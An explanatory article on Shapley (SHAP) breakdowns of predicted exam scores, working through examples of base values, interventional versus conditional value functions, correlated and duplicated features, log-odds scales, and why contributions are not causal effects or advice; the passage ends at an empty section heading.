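# Shapley explanations of predicted scores: what learners can and cannot read from them

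## What does a Shapley breakdown of a predicted score say?

A Shapley breakdown explains a single prediction. It takes the difference between a statistical model's prediction for one person and the model's average prediction, and divides it among the pieces of information that went into the model. Each piece receives a positive or negative amount, and the amounts add up to the difference. Some educational software shows learners a list of these amounts next to a predicted grade, exam mark or risk of failing. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 for game theory, to share out the gains of cooperation among players. Most people who apply it to predictions know it as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the name of a family of methods and of the software that computes them.

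Suppose a learner opens a course page mid-term and sees a predicted exam mark of 50. A bar chart below it starts from 60, which a caption gives as the average prediction. The "prior grade" bar subtracts 6 points, the "quizzes completed" bar subtracts 4, and the "forum posts" row shows 0. Each of these numbers depends on choices that the chart doesn't show, but the learner may well think the chart explains everything because the numbers add up to the predicted mark.

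### The model, the base value and the value function

The 50 is the *predicted score*, the model's output for this learner. The *real score* is the mark the learner will go on to get, which nobody knows yet. The model computes the predicted score from its inputs, or *features*, and in this example it has three: prior grade (P), quizzes completed (Q) and forum posts (F). The developer has standardised them, which means rescaling each one so that the average learner sits at 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The model is

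$$\text{predicted score} = 60 + 6P + 4Q + 0F.$$

This learner is at −1 on every feature, which means somewhat below average in prior grade, quizzes and forum posts. The model therefore predicts a score of 60 − 6 − 4 − 0 = 50. Working prediction systems usually have more features and formulas that are much harder to read, but this model is simple enough that anyone can check the breakdown by hand.

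The chart starts at 60, the *base value*, which is the model's average prediction over the *background data*, a set of learners used for comparison. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, describes the base value as the prediction one would make "if we did not know any features". It equals the constant in the equation only because the features are standardised. Each feature has an average of 0, so the terms for P, Q and F add nothing to the average prediction.

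The software predicts 60 when it treats every feature as unknown and 50 when it uses all three. A Shapley breakdown also needs predictions for when only some features are known, which the *value function*, written v, supplies. For a set S of features, v(S) is the expected prediction when the software holds the features in S at this learner's values and fills in the others from the background data. It can fill them in independently of the known features or with values that are likely given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, judge the value function to be often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. In the example, the software fills in the unknown features independently, so an unknown feature averages out to 0 and drops from the sum.

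| Features known | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 60 |
| P | 54 |
| Q | 56 |
| F | 60 |
| P and Q | 50 |
| P and F | 54 |
| Q and F | 56 |
| P, Q and F | 50 |

### From partial predictions to contributions

Now reveal the features one at a time and note how far the expected prediction moves as each arrives. In the order P, Q, F it goes from 60 to 54, then to 50, then stays put. Three features allow six orders. The *Shapley value* of a feature is its average move over all of them:

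$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the full set of features and d is their number, here 3. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. The square bracket holds the marginal contribution, the change in the expected prediction when feature i joins the features in S. The fraction is a weight. As Sarpong and Commey explain, it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when one draws an order at random (an exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). For prior grade there are four possible sets: nothing, Q, F, and Q with F. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the table supplies the rest:

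$$\phi_P = \tfrac13(54-60) + \tfrac16(50-56) + \tfrac16(54-60) + \tfrac13(50-56) = -6$$

Each bracket equals −6, so their weighted average is also −6. The same calculation gives −4 for quizzes and 0 for forum posts. The three contributions sum to −10, the change from 60 to 50.

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the learner's value minus the average value, here 6 × (−1 − 0) and 4 × (−1 − 0). Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, state this rule for any linear model when the software fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use an older name for the quantity, "situational importance". The name fits because a contribution depends on both the feature's weight in the model and how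 far the learner is from average. A learner with an exactly average prior grade would see a 0 beside it, although prior grade has the largest coefficient in the equation. The learner in the example sees a 0 beside forum posts because the model does not use them. The chart shows both zeros the same way. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's illustration, the model is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, both features average 0, and an instance with values of one half and one third receives contributions of 1 and −1, which are equal in size even though the coefficients are not.

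Averaging over orders matters when features *interact*, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. With an interaction term added, the model becomes 60 + 6P + 4Q + 4PQ, and the same learner's predicted score is now 54. If prior grade comes first, it lowers the expected prediction by 6, and quizzes then change nothing. If quizzes come first, they lower it by 4, and prior grade lowers it by only 2 more. The Shapley values are the averages, −4 for prior grade and −2 for quizzes. The chart's bar for prior grade would therefore show a drop of 4, although prior grade lowers the prediction by 6 in one order and 2 in the other, never by 4.

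Exact calculation takes a lot of computation as features are added. Three features make eight sets, and twenty make more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. Beyond that, software either uses the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a collection of decision trees, or estimates the average from a sample of orders.

### Why this way of dividing, and who chose it

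One could divide the 10 missing points in many ways, and the case for Shapley's way rests on a theorem. Shapley asked how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, wrote down conditions for a fair division, and proved that exactly one rule satisfies them. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives these conditions as three axioms, as Shapley did, while writers on machine learning usually split them into four.

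*Efficiency* requires the contributions to add up to the difference between the predicted score and the base value, which is −10 here. *Symmetry* requires two features to receive equal contributions if they would change the expected prediction by the same amount, whichever other features the software has already been given. The *dummy* axiom gives 0 to a feature that never changes the expected prediction, such as forum posts in the example. *Additivity* concerns sums of models. If a college predicts a final mark by adding the outputs of a coursework model and an exam model, a feature's contribution to the predicted final mark must equal the sum of its contributions to the two models' predictions.

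Of the four properties, additivity is the hardest to justify as a matter of fairness. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) cite a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient". They also describe an alternative rule without additivity, which gives dummy features 0 and splits the total equally among the other features. The learner in the example would then get −5 for prior grade and −5 for quizzes. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy, but it ignores the difference between the coefficients 6 and 4. Additivity is therefore justified for a model that is itself a sum, though Kumar and colleagues doubt that it is justified for models that multiply features together.

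Shapley's players were people or firms. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) treated feature values as the players and divided the change in a model's prediction among them. They were responding to earlier methods that hid one feature at a time and checked whether the output changed. Suppose a rule outputs 1 if at least one of two yes-or-no features is 1, and both are 1. Hiding either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so the earlier methods gave neither feature any credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko hid every combination of features. With both hidden, the expected output is 3/4, because three of the four possible cases give a 1. The actual output is 1/4 higher, and each feature receives half of that difference, or 1/8. They also provided a sampling method to make the calculation practical, and their later paper covered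 models that predict a quantity, such as a mark, as well as those that predict a class.

Lundberg and Lee brought the idea into general use. They showed that six existing explanation methods all produce a list with a base value and one number per feature. They also proposed three conditions for such a list and showed that only Shapley values satisfy them. The base value and the feature numbers must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes to rely on that feature as much as before or more.

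Each of these theorems proves that there is only one fair division once the value function is chosen, but none of them determines which value function to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared several ways of applying Shapley's formula to a model. They found that the results differ greatly and concluded that this makes the claim of uniqueness meaningless. That conclusion is too strong if the software names its value function and background data, because the division is then unique for that choice, but it is justified for a chart that names neither.

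### Compared with whom?

Changing the background data can reverse the sign of a bar. Suppose the software compares the same learner only with others who entered through a foundation route, whose prior grades average −1.5 and whose quiz counts average −0.5. The model and the predicted score of 50 stay the same, but the base value is now 60 − 9 − 2 = 49. Prior grade contributes 6 × (−1 + 1.5) = +3, quizzes contribute 4 × (−1 + 0.5) = −2, and forum posts still contribute 0. Both charts are correct, even though prior grade is the main reason for the low prediction when the learner is compared with the whole cohort and raises the prediction when the comparison is with the foundation group.

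*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that whoever builds the explanation should choose background data to suit the reader's question. Kumar and colleagues phrase the question behind an ordinary breakdown as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the prediction and E(f(x)) the average prediction. They add that the average may be a poor comparison, since perhaps no case resembles it. If a model gives half a class a 90% chance of passing and the other half 30%, the base value is 60%, which is not the prediction for any student. A learner with a predicted score of 50 who hoped for 70 may ask "why 50 and not 70?", and contributions measured from a base value of 60 do not answer that.

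### Points, probabilities and log-odds

The contributions in the example are in exam marks, but models that predict pass or fail often use another scale. By default, SHAP explains the output of XGBoost classifiers in log-odds, according to the documentation for its *waterfall plot*, the standard chart for a single prediction. XGBoost is a widely used program for building tree-based models. The log-odds of passing are the natural logarithm of the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, about 73% has log-odds of 1, and about 95% has log-odds of 3.

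Contributions in log-odds can be added together, but they do not convert into percentage points at a fixed rate. A contribution of −0.6 lowers the probability of passing from about 65% to 50% for a learner whose log-odds fall from 0.6 to 0, but only from about 95% to 92% for one whose log-odds fall from 3 to 2.4. In both cases, it is wrong to read −0.6 as "60% less likely to pass" or as a drop of six-tenths of a percentage point.

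The base value has the same problem. If one learner has log-odds of 0 and another has 4, the average is 2, which corresponds to 88%. Their probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. A developer who converts the base value to a percentage and labels it "average chance of passing" therefore puts a wrong number on the chart, even though every contribution is right.

The waterfall chart also shows the learner at most ten rows unless the developer changes the setting. If the model has too many features to fit, the chart combines the least influential ones into the last row. The rows still add up, but the last one may include some features that raise the score and others that lower it.

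### Three things a learner might take it to mean

A learner could take the row "quizzes completed: −4" as a report on the model, meaning that, given the comparison group, the low quiz count accounts for 4 of the 10 points between 60 and 50. An explanation is *faithful* when it is correct about how the model produced its prediction or would change it. Faithfulness always depends on the question being answered. The breakdown in the example is faithful on the question of how these features divide the gap between this prediction and the average one, as the equation confirms.

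The learner could also read the row as a claim that doing few quizzes will lower their exam score by 4 marks. This is the *causal reading*, which treats a contribution as the feature's effect on the real score. Or the learner could read the row as advice to do more quizzes, which is the *actionable reading*. The chart looks the same under all three readings, and ordinary phrases such as "because of" and "lowered your score" fit any of them.

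The causal reading of a breakdown can be false even when the breakdown is faithful. Suppose that on one course, quizzes teach the material, and completing a standard deviation more of them raises the exam mark by 4 points. On another course, quizzes teach nothing, but determined learners complete more of them and also revise harder. Determination there is a *confounder*, something that influences both a feature and the real score, so the two are linked even if the feature isn't a cause. Records from the two courses could lead a developer to the same equation, and the learner would get the same −4. The breakdown depends only on the model and the background data, so the learner cannot tell from it which course they are on.

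*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives a case of this kind with simulated data, so the true effects were known. The model predicted whether customers would renew a subscription, and SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering bugs made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they encountered and reported more bugs, and they were also more likely to renew. Bug reports were therefore useful for prediction, and SHAP correctly showed that the model used them, but "making correlations transparent does not make them causal", as Dillon and colleagues write.

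Even a faithful breakdown doesn't necessarily tell a person how to raise their predicted score. Kumar and colleagues give a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A person at x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 against an average of 0, so the feature's contribution is +2. This is the highest prediction the model can give, so moving x in either direction would lower it, even though an above-average x with a positive contribution might suggest raising x further. The contribution compares the person's prediction with the average, but advice would require comparing it with the prediction at another value of x they could reach.

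The learner's linear model avoids that trap, and moving from −1 to the average number of quizzes would raise the predicted score by 4. Whether the exam mark would also rise depends on which of the two courses the learner is taking. Prior grade has the longest bar on the chart, and it may well be a cause of exam performance if what the learner mastered last year makes this year's material easier, but the learner cannot change it.

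## What happens to the breakdown when a learner's features are correlated?

Learners who complete many quizzes often post more in the course forum too. Features that rise and fall together are *correlated*. A correlation coefficient measures how closely they do so, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one falls as the other rises). The breakdown in the example ignored this correlation. When the number of quizzes was unknown, the software filled it in from the whole background data, even if the learner was already known to post rarely. It could instead have used the forum posts to estimate the number of quizzes. The predicted score would still be 50 and the base value 60, but the bars between them would change.

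### Two ways to fill in an unknown feature

An *interventional* value function keeps the learner's values for the known features S and takes the other values from the background data without regard to them:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here f is the model, $x_S$ holds the learner's known values, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds a randomly drawn background learner's values for the remaining features. The software combines the two into one artificial record, runs the model on it, and averages the outputs over many background learners. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that this removes the correlation between known and unknown features but keeps the correlations among the unknown features.

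A *conditional* value function averages only over learners who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If S contains only forum posts, this is the average prediction for learners who post as often as this learner does. Many papers call interventional values "marginal" and conditional values "observational". Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

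### How an unused feature gets a share of the score

Suppose quizzes and forum posts have a correlation of 0.8, and prior grade is unrelated to both. The model is still 60 + 6P + 4Q + 0F, and the learner is still at −1 on every feature. To find the conditional values, the software needs to know what to expect of the unknown features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give a general formula for features that jointly follow a normal distribution. With standardised features and one relevant known feature, it reduces to the correlation times the known value:

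$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid F = -1] = 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.8$$

A learner at −1 on forum posts is therefore expected to be at −0.8 on quizzes. That lowers the expected prediction by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 points, from 60 to 56.8, before the software uses the quiz count.

| Features known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 60 |
| P | 54 | 54 |
| Q | 56 | 56 |
| F | 60 | 56.8 |
| P and Q | 50 | 50 |
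| P and F | 54 | 50.8 |
| Q and F | 56 | 56 |
| P, Q and F | 50 | 50 |

The columns differ only in the two rows where forum posts are known and quizzes are not. Shapley's formula, with the same weights as before, gives

$$\phi_F = \tfrac13(56.8-60) + \tfrac16(50.8-54) + \tfrac16(56-56) + \tfrac13(50-50) = -1.6$$

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13(56-60) + \tfrac16(50-54) + \tfrac16(56-56.8) + \tfrac13(50-50.8) = -2.4$$

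Forum posts lower the expected prediction by 3.2 in the half of the orders where they come before quizzes, and don't change it in the other half. Quizzes lower it by 4 when they come before forum posts and by 0.8 when they come after. Prior grade lowers it by 6 in every order. Averaging over the orders gives a conditional breakdown of −6 for prior grade, −2.4 for quizzes and −1.6 for forum posts, while the interventional breakdown is still −6, −4 and 0.

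The −1.6 correctly reflects what this learner's forum activity indicates about the prediction. Someone who knew only that this learner rarely posts would expect a lower prediction, because learners who rarely post usually complete fewer quizzes. But the −1.6 is misleading as a description of the equation, where forum posts have a coefficient of 0. A learner who posts as rarely but completes an exactly average number of quizzes would see −1.6 for forum posts and +1.6 for quizzes. The quiz bar is positive even though the count is average, because the count is higher than expected for someone who posts so rarely.

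### Combinations that no learner has

Interventional values keep the forum bar at 0, but they are calculated from artificial records, some of which may be impossible. Suppose a model uses the number of quizzes and logins. To find the expected prediction when only the number of quizzes is known, the software may combine one learner's 20 quizzes with another learner's zero logins. Nobody can take an online quiz without logging in, so the training data contain no such record. The model still returns a prediction for it, which goes into the breakdown.

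A simple example shows how much can depend on it. Half the learners in a class log in regularly and complete 20 quizzes, and the model predicts 70 for them. The other half never log in and complete no quizzes, and the model predicts 50. The base value is 60, so an active learner's contributions must add up to +10. The table compares three models that all make these predictions and also predict 50 for someone who logs in but takes no quizzes. They differ only in their predictions for someone who completes 20 quizzes but never logs in.

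| Prediction for 20 quizzes and no logins | Quizzes | Logins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +5 | +5 |
| 70 | +10 | 0 |
| 90 | +15 | −5 |

In the last row, the expected prediction is 80 (the average of 70 and 90) when only quizzes are known, and 60 (the average of 70 and 50) when only logins are known. Quizzes therefore add 20 if they come first and 10 if they come second, while logins add 0 if they come first and subtract 10 if they come second. The chart would show an active learner that logging in regularly lowered the score, only because of the model's output for a learner who cannot exist. Conditional values are +5 for each feature under all three models.

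A model *extrapolates* when it predicts outside the region its training data cover. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied how extrapolation affects methods that shuffle one feature's values among the people in a dataset and measure how much worse the predictions become. They simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients. Five had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. When the model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, or a neural network, these methods ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with a coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. They ranked the features correctly when the model was linear.

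Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two correlated features. A random forest reproduced this well where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, its predictions depended on both features. Shuffling one feature's values creates many records in those corners. They also give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

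Hooker and Mentch did not test Shapley values, but Kumar and colleagues extend the objection to interventional Shapley values, which rely on the same kind of splicing. The problem is almost unavoidable when one feature is calculated from others. If a model uses total quiz points, number of quizzes and average points per quiz, nearly every splice has an average that doesn't match the other two numbers. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) still treats extrapolation as a basic flaw of unrestricted shuffling and proposes measures that reduce or eliminate it.

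In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested Shapley values on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. The *data manifold* is the region of realistic feature combinations, and interventional values leave it whenever they splice correlated features. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features pointed to the opposite value, making these cases outliers. A model learned to pick out the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest contributions to those five features. Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional values failed far less often.

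Splicing caused the errors. Combining features from a case with hidden value 0 and a case with hidden value 1 produces a record that looks like an outlier, even if both original cases were normal. The test suits conditional values unusually well because the model's only task was to detect broken correlations and Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data. Splicing should cause much smaller errors for a model that predicts exam marks from a few loosely related features.

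### Duplicated features

Correlation is at its strongest when one feature duplicates another. Suppose every learner's standardised quiz count equals their standardised forum count, so that Q = F. The models below then give every learner the same predicted score. The learner at −1 gets these interventional contributions:

| Model | Quizzes | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 + 6P + 4Q | −4 | 0 |
| 60 + 6P + 2Q + 2F | −2 | −2 |
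| 60 + 6P + 14Q − 10F | −14 | +10 |

These equations predict the same score for every real learner, so the choice between them depends on the training method. All three give conditional values of −2 for quizzes and −2 for forum posts, because the two features carry the same information. Frye and colleagues prove more generally that any two models with identical outputs on the data have identical conditional breakdowns, although their interventional breakdowns can differ.

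They argue that interventional values can hide discrimination. Using US census data, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its average interventional value for sex was zero, although other features evidently supplied much of the same information. The conditional values for the two networks were similar. A college that drops a sensitive feature from its model could get an equally reassuring value of zero for that feature.

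Conditional values have their own difficulty with duplicates, which Kumar and colleagues derive from Shapley's formula. Take two features, A and B, and add a third, C, that always equals B. Write Δ(i, S) for the change in the expected prediction when feature i joins the set S. With three features, A comes first in a third of the orders, and in the rest at least one copy of B is already known. B has an effect only if it arrives before C. That happens with B first in a third of the orders, and with B directly after A in a sixth. The conditional contributions are therefore

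$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\Delta(A,\varnothing) + \tfrac23\Delta(A,B), \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13\Delta(B,\varnothing) + \tfrac16\Delta(B,A)$$

Without C, each feature comes first in half of the orders:

$$\phi'_A = \tfrac12\Delta(A,\varnothing) + \tfrac12\Delta(A,B), \qquad \phi'_B = \tfrac12\Delta(B,\varnothing) + \tfrac12\Delta(B,A)$$

Listing B twice thus changes A's contribution as well as B's, unless A has the same effect whether or not B is known. Prior grade meets this condition in the linear example, so its contribution would stay at −6. In the earlier model with an interaction, 60 + 6P + 4Q + 4PQ, prior grade lowers the expected prediction by 6 or by 2, depending on the order, which gave −4 for prior grade and −2 for quizzes. If the platform also lists a second record of the same quiz count, prior grade's contribution shrinks to −3.3 and each quiz record gets −1.3. Prior grade now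 looks less important and quizzes, at −2.7 in total, look more important, although no prediction has changed. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the developer's decision about which features to list affects the explanation. They discuss using causal knowledge to restrict the orders as one possible solution. An interventional breakdown of the original model would show 0 for the second record and leave the other contributions unchanged.

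### Which value function is right?

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional values by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Someone could change the quiz count in the software and leave the other fields as they are. The output would then change only according to the model's formula, regardless of how quizzes and forum posts are related among real learners. In this technical sense the inputs cause the output, and the interventional value function gives the expected output after someone sets the inputs in S. "Interventional" refers to this change of inputs, so interventional values don't show what would happen to a learner who actually did more quizzes.

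Janzing and colleagues' central example is a model that returns its first input and ignores the second. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and in the data they are always equal. For a person with two 1s, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2. Interventional values attribute the whole difference to the first input, while conditional values attribute 1/4 to each. Janzing and colleagues call conditional values flawed because they attribute half the difference to an input the model ignores.

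Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position through Shapley's axioms. In the conditional column above, forum posts change the expected prediction, so giving them −1.6 does not break the dummy axiom. But Sundararajan and Najmi argue that users care about a different rule, which conditional values do break: a feature should get 0 if the *model* does not use it. They trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the features had a coefficient of zero, but conditional values still assigned them contributions.

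Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional values can be hard to estimate. If the software looks for exact matches and no other learner shares this learner's prior grade, quiz count or forum count, any one of the three features identifies the learner. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference, so averaged over all orders, each gets −3.3, whatever the coefficients. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten contributions identical in the same way. The software can accept near matches instead, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different results with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and saw no clear way to choose between them.

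Aas and colleagues treat the value function as an estimate of the prediction when only some features are known. Such an estimate is poor if it ignores how the known features are related to the others, and the conditional expectation has the smallest expected squared error. They proposed several ways to estimate this expectation and compared them with Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any type of model, which assumes independent features. In a simulation with a linear model and three normally distributed features, every proposed method was more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder simulation with ten skewed features, the average error per contribution was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for the best of their methods.

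These figures don't settle the dispute, because Aas and colleagues measured errors against the conditional values, which they took as the truth. Janzing and colleagues ran simulations, and an experiment with smartphone motion data, in which they took the correct contribution to be the coefficient times the distance from the average. Interventional values had to come out closer, because that product is the interventional value for a linear model. The experiments show that the software in each case approximates its intended quantity, but they can't show which quantity a reader needs.

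Conditional methods and Kernel SHAP can break down the same prediction very differently. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from bank transactions, using 28 features, many of them strongly correlated. They sorted the features into 12 groups and added up the contributions within each. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted probability of default the most under their conditional method and lowered it the most under Kernel SHAP.

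Frye and colleagues add that conditional values can describe the data as well as the model. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no features, each about the use of one drug. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the dataset. For a model that predicts well, conditional values therefore indicate which features carry information about the outcome, including features the model does not need.

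### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that no single value function is right in general. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and illustrate the difference with three experiments on linear or logistic models.

The mortality experiment used health survey data on 25,535 people in the United States. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it in the explanation. Its interventional contribution was zero, but its conditional contribution was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features in the model. The conditional explanation gave those other features relatively less credit. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to check whether a model relies indirectly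 on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. A learner who saw the nonzero contribution could not tell from it that the model never received the feature.

The loan experiment used a logistic regression model trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether applicants would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, once with the interventional value function and once with the conditional one. Up to ten features were then changed to their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and the predicted log-odds of default were recorded. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. The conditional values had given some credit to features with little or no weight in the model, and changing those features had little effect on the prediction.

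The loan result supports interventional values for questions about the model, but the test favours them. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is the change from setting the feature to its average, so no other ranking could do better at each step. The applicants were also hypothetical, and nobody checked whether a real person could change one feature without affecting the others, or whether the change would make them more likely to repay.

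The gene experiment had the opposite result. Chen and colleagues started with measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of the genes at random. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one or a few of a group of correlated features. Ranking genes by average conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value, and both did better than chance. The lasso had sometimes kept a gene that was only correlated with one of the 40, and conditional values gave some of that gene's credit to the one that affected the response.

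An elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, achieved much the same result. Its interventional values also recovered more of the genes than the lasso's did. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A feature's credit therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the value function.

By this reasoning, a chart meant to show how a model reached its prediction should use interventional values, because a learner who sees −1.6 beside forum posts will assume that the model uses forum posts. Conditional values suit a teacher or researcher who wants to know which records are informative about a cohort. The choice is less clear for flexible models with strongly correlated features, where interventional values may reflect the model's behaviour on impossible records. Chen and colleagues regard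 independent features as the best case, because the two kinds of value are then the same, and suggest redesigning models around independent underlying factors.

### Which version does the software compute?

The label "SHAP" can refer to either interventional or conditional Shapley values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common one, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard. The confusion goes back to Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP values with conditional expectations and then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. Kernel SHAP therefore computes interventional values, as Janzing and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues point out.

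For models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost, developers mostly use the faster TreeSHAP. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use interventional values by default and also offer a *path-dependent* calculation. In each tree, this calculation follows the learner's branch when the split is on a known feature; otherwise it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

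Kumar and colleagues class the path-dependent version as conditional, but it captures correlation only as far as the trees record it and gives no credit to features they never use. In the simulation with ten skewed features, Aas and colleagues measured an average error of 1.181 for the version of TreeSHAP then available, almost the same as Kernel SHAP's 1.182. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's results on the drug data roughly followed the interventional ones. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) lists path-dependent values as a separate kind.

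Developers who want conditional values usually have to choose them deliberately, for example by using shapr, an R package that grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues. The package offers several estimation methods, which can give different answers for the same learner. If a caption says only "SHAP values", a reader can't tell which type of value or estimation method was used, or whether to expect 0 or −1.6 beside forum posts.

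## Does the breakdown show how the model would respond to a change?

In many models, fixing a feature with a contribution of −5 would not raise the predicted score by 5 points, even when the software has calculated every contribution correctly. A learner who sees the −5 may conclude that the feature took away 5 points and that fixing it would restore them. This is a claim about the model, not about the exam mark, and anyone who can run the software can test it by changing the input and noting the new predicted score. The claim holds for the quiz count in the linear example. The contributions in this section are interventional, and the failures in the small examples do not depend on correlated features.

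### A bonus that requires two pieces of work

Suppose a model predicts 50 marks for an essay and adds a bonus of 10 for learners who submit both a draft and a revision. The software compares a learner who submitted neither with a single learner who submitted both, so the predicted score is 50 and the base value is 60. If the software reveals the missing draft first, the prediction falls from 60 to 50, and the missing revision then changes nothing. In the other order, the missing revision accounts for the whole drop. The Shapley values average the two orders, so each feature gets −5. But if the learner submits only a draft, the predicted score stays at 50.

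Models that respond differently to a change can produce the same two bars. The table also includes a model that gives 5 points for each piece of work and one that gives the full 10 for either piece. All three models predict 50 for this learner and 60 for the comparison learner.

| Model | Draft | Revision | Gain from adding only a draft | Gain from adding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points if both submitted | −5 | −5 | 0 | 10 |
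| 5 points for each | −5 | −5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 points if either submitted | −5 | −5 | 10 | 10 |

With two features, the Shapley value for the missing draft averages its effect when the revision is present, as it is for the comparison learner, and its effect when the revision is missing, as it is for the explained learner. Only the second effect describes what submitting a draft would do. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of changing one input is only one of the marginal contributions in the average. Shapley's formula gives it a weight of 1/d, where d is the number of features, so in a model with 20 features it gets a twentieth of the weight. The rest goes to contributions from records in which at least one other feature also has a background learner's value.

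### A step of a different size

The essay example fails because the features interact, but even with a single feature, a contribution can fail to show how the model would respond to a change. Suppose a model predicts a score of 50 + 10h, where h is a learner's standardised study hours. A learner with average study hours (h = 0) has a predicted score of 50. This equals the base value, so the contribution of study hours is 0, even though increasing h by 1 would raise the predicted score by 10 points.

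Now suppose that the prediction rises with study hours up to a point and then falls:

$$\text{predicted score} = 60 - 5(h-1)^2$$

If h follows a standard normal distribution, (h − 1)² averages 2, and the base value is 60 − 10 = 50. A learner at h = 1.5 has a predicted score of 58.75 and a contribution of +8.75. Raising h by one unit, to 2.5, would lower the predicted score by 10 points to 48.75. Studying slightly less, at h = 1, would raise it by 1.25 points to 60.

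The contribution does not measure the slope, the rate at which the prediction changes as the feature changes, in either model. In the linear model, a learner away from the average could work out the slope by dividing the contribution by their distance from the average. This does not work for a learner at the average, because both numbers are 0. In the curved model, the same division gives a gain of about 5.8 points per unit, but the next unit would lower the predicted score by 10 points.

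### Products and the additivity axiom

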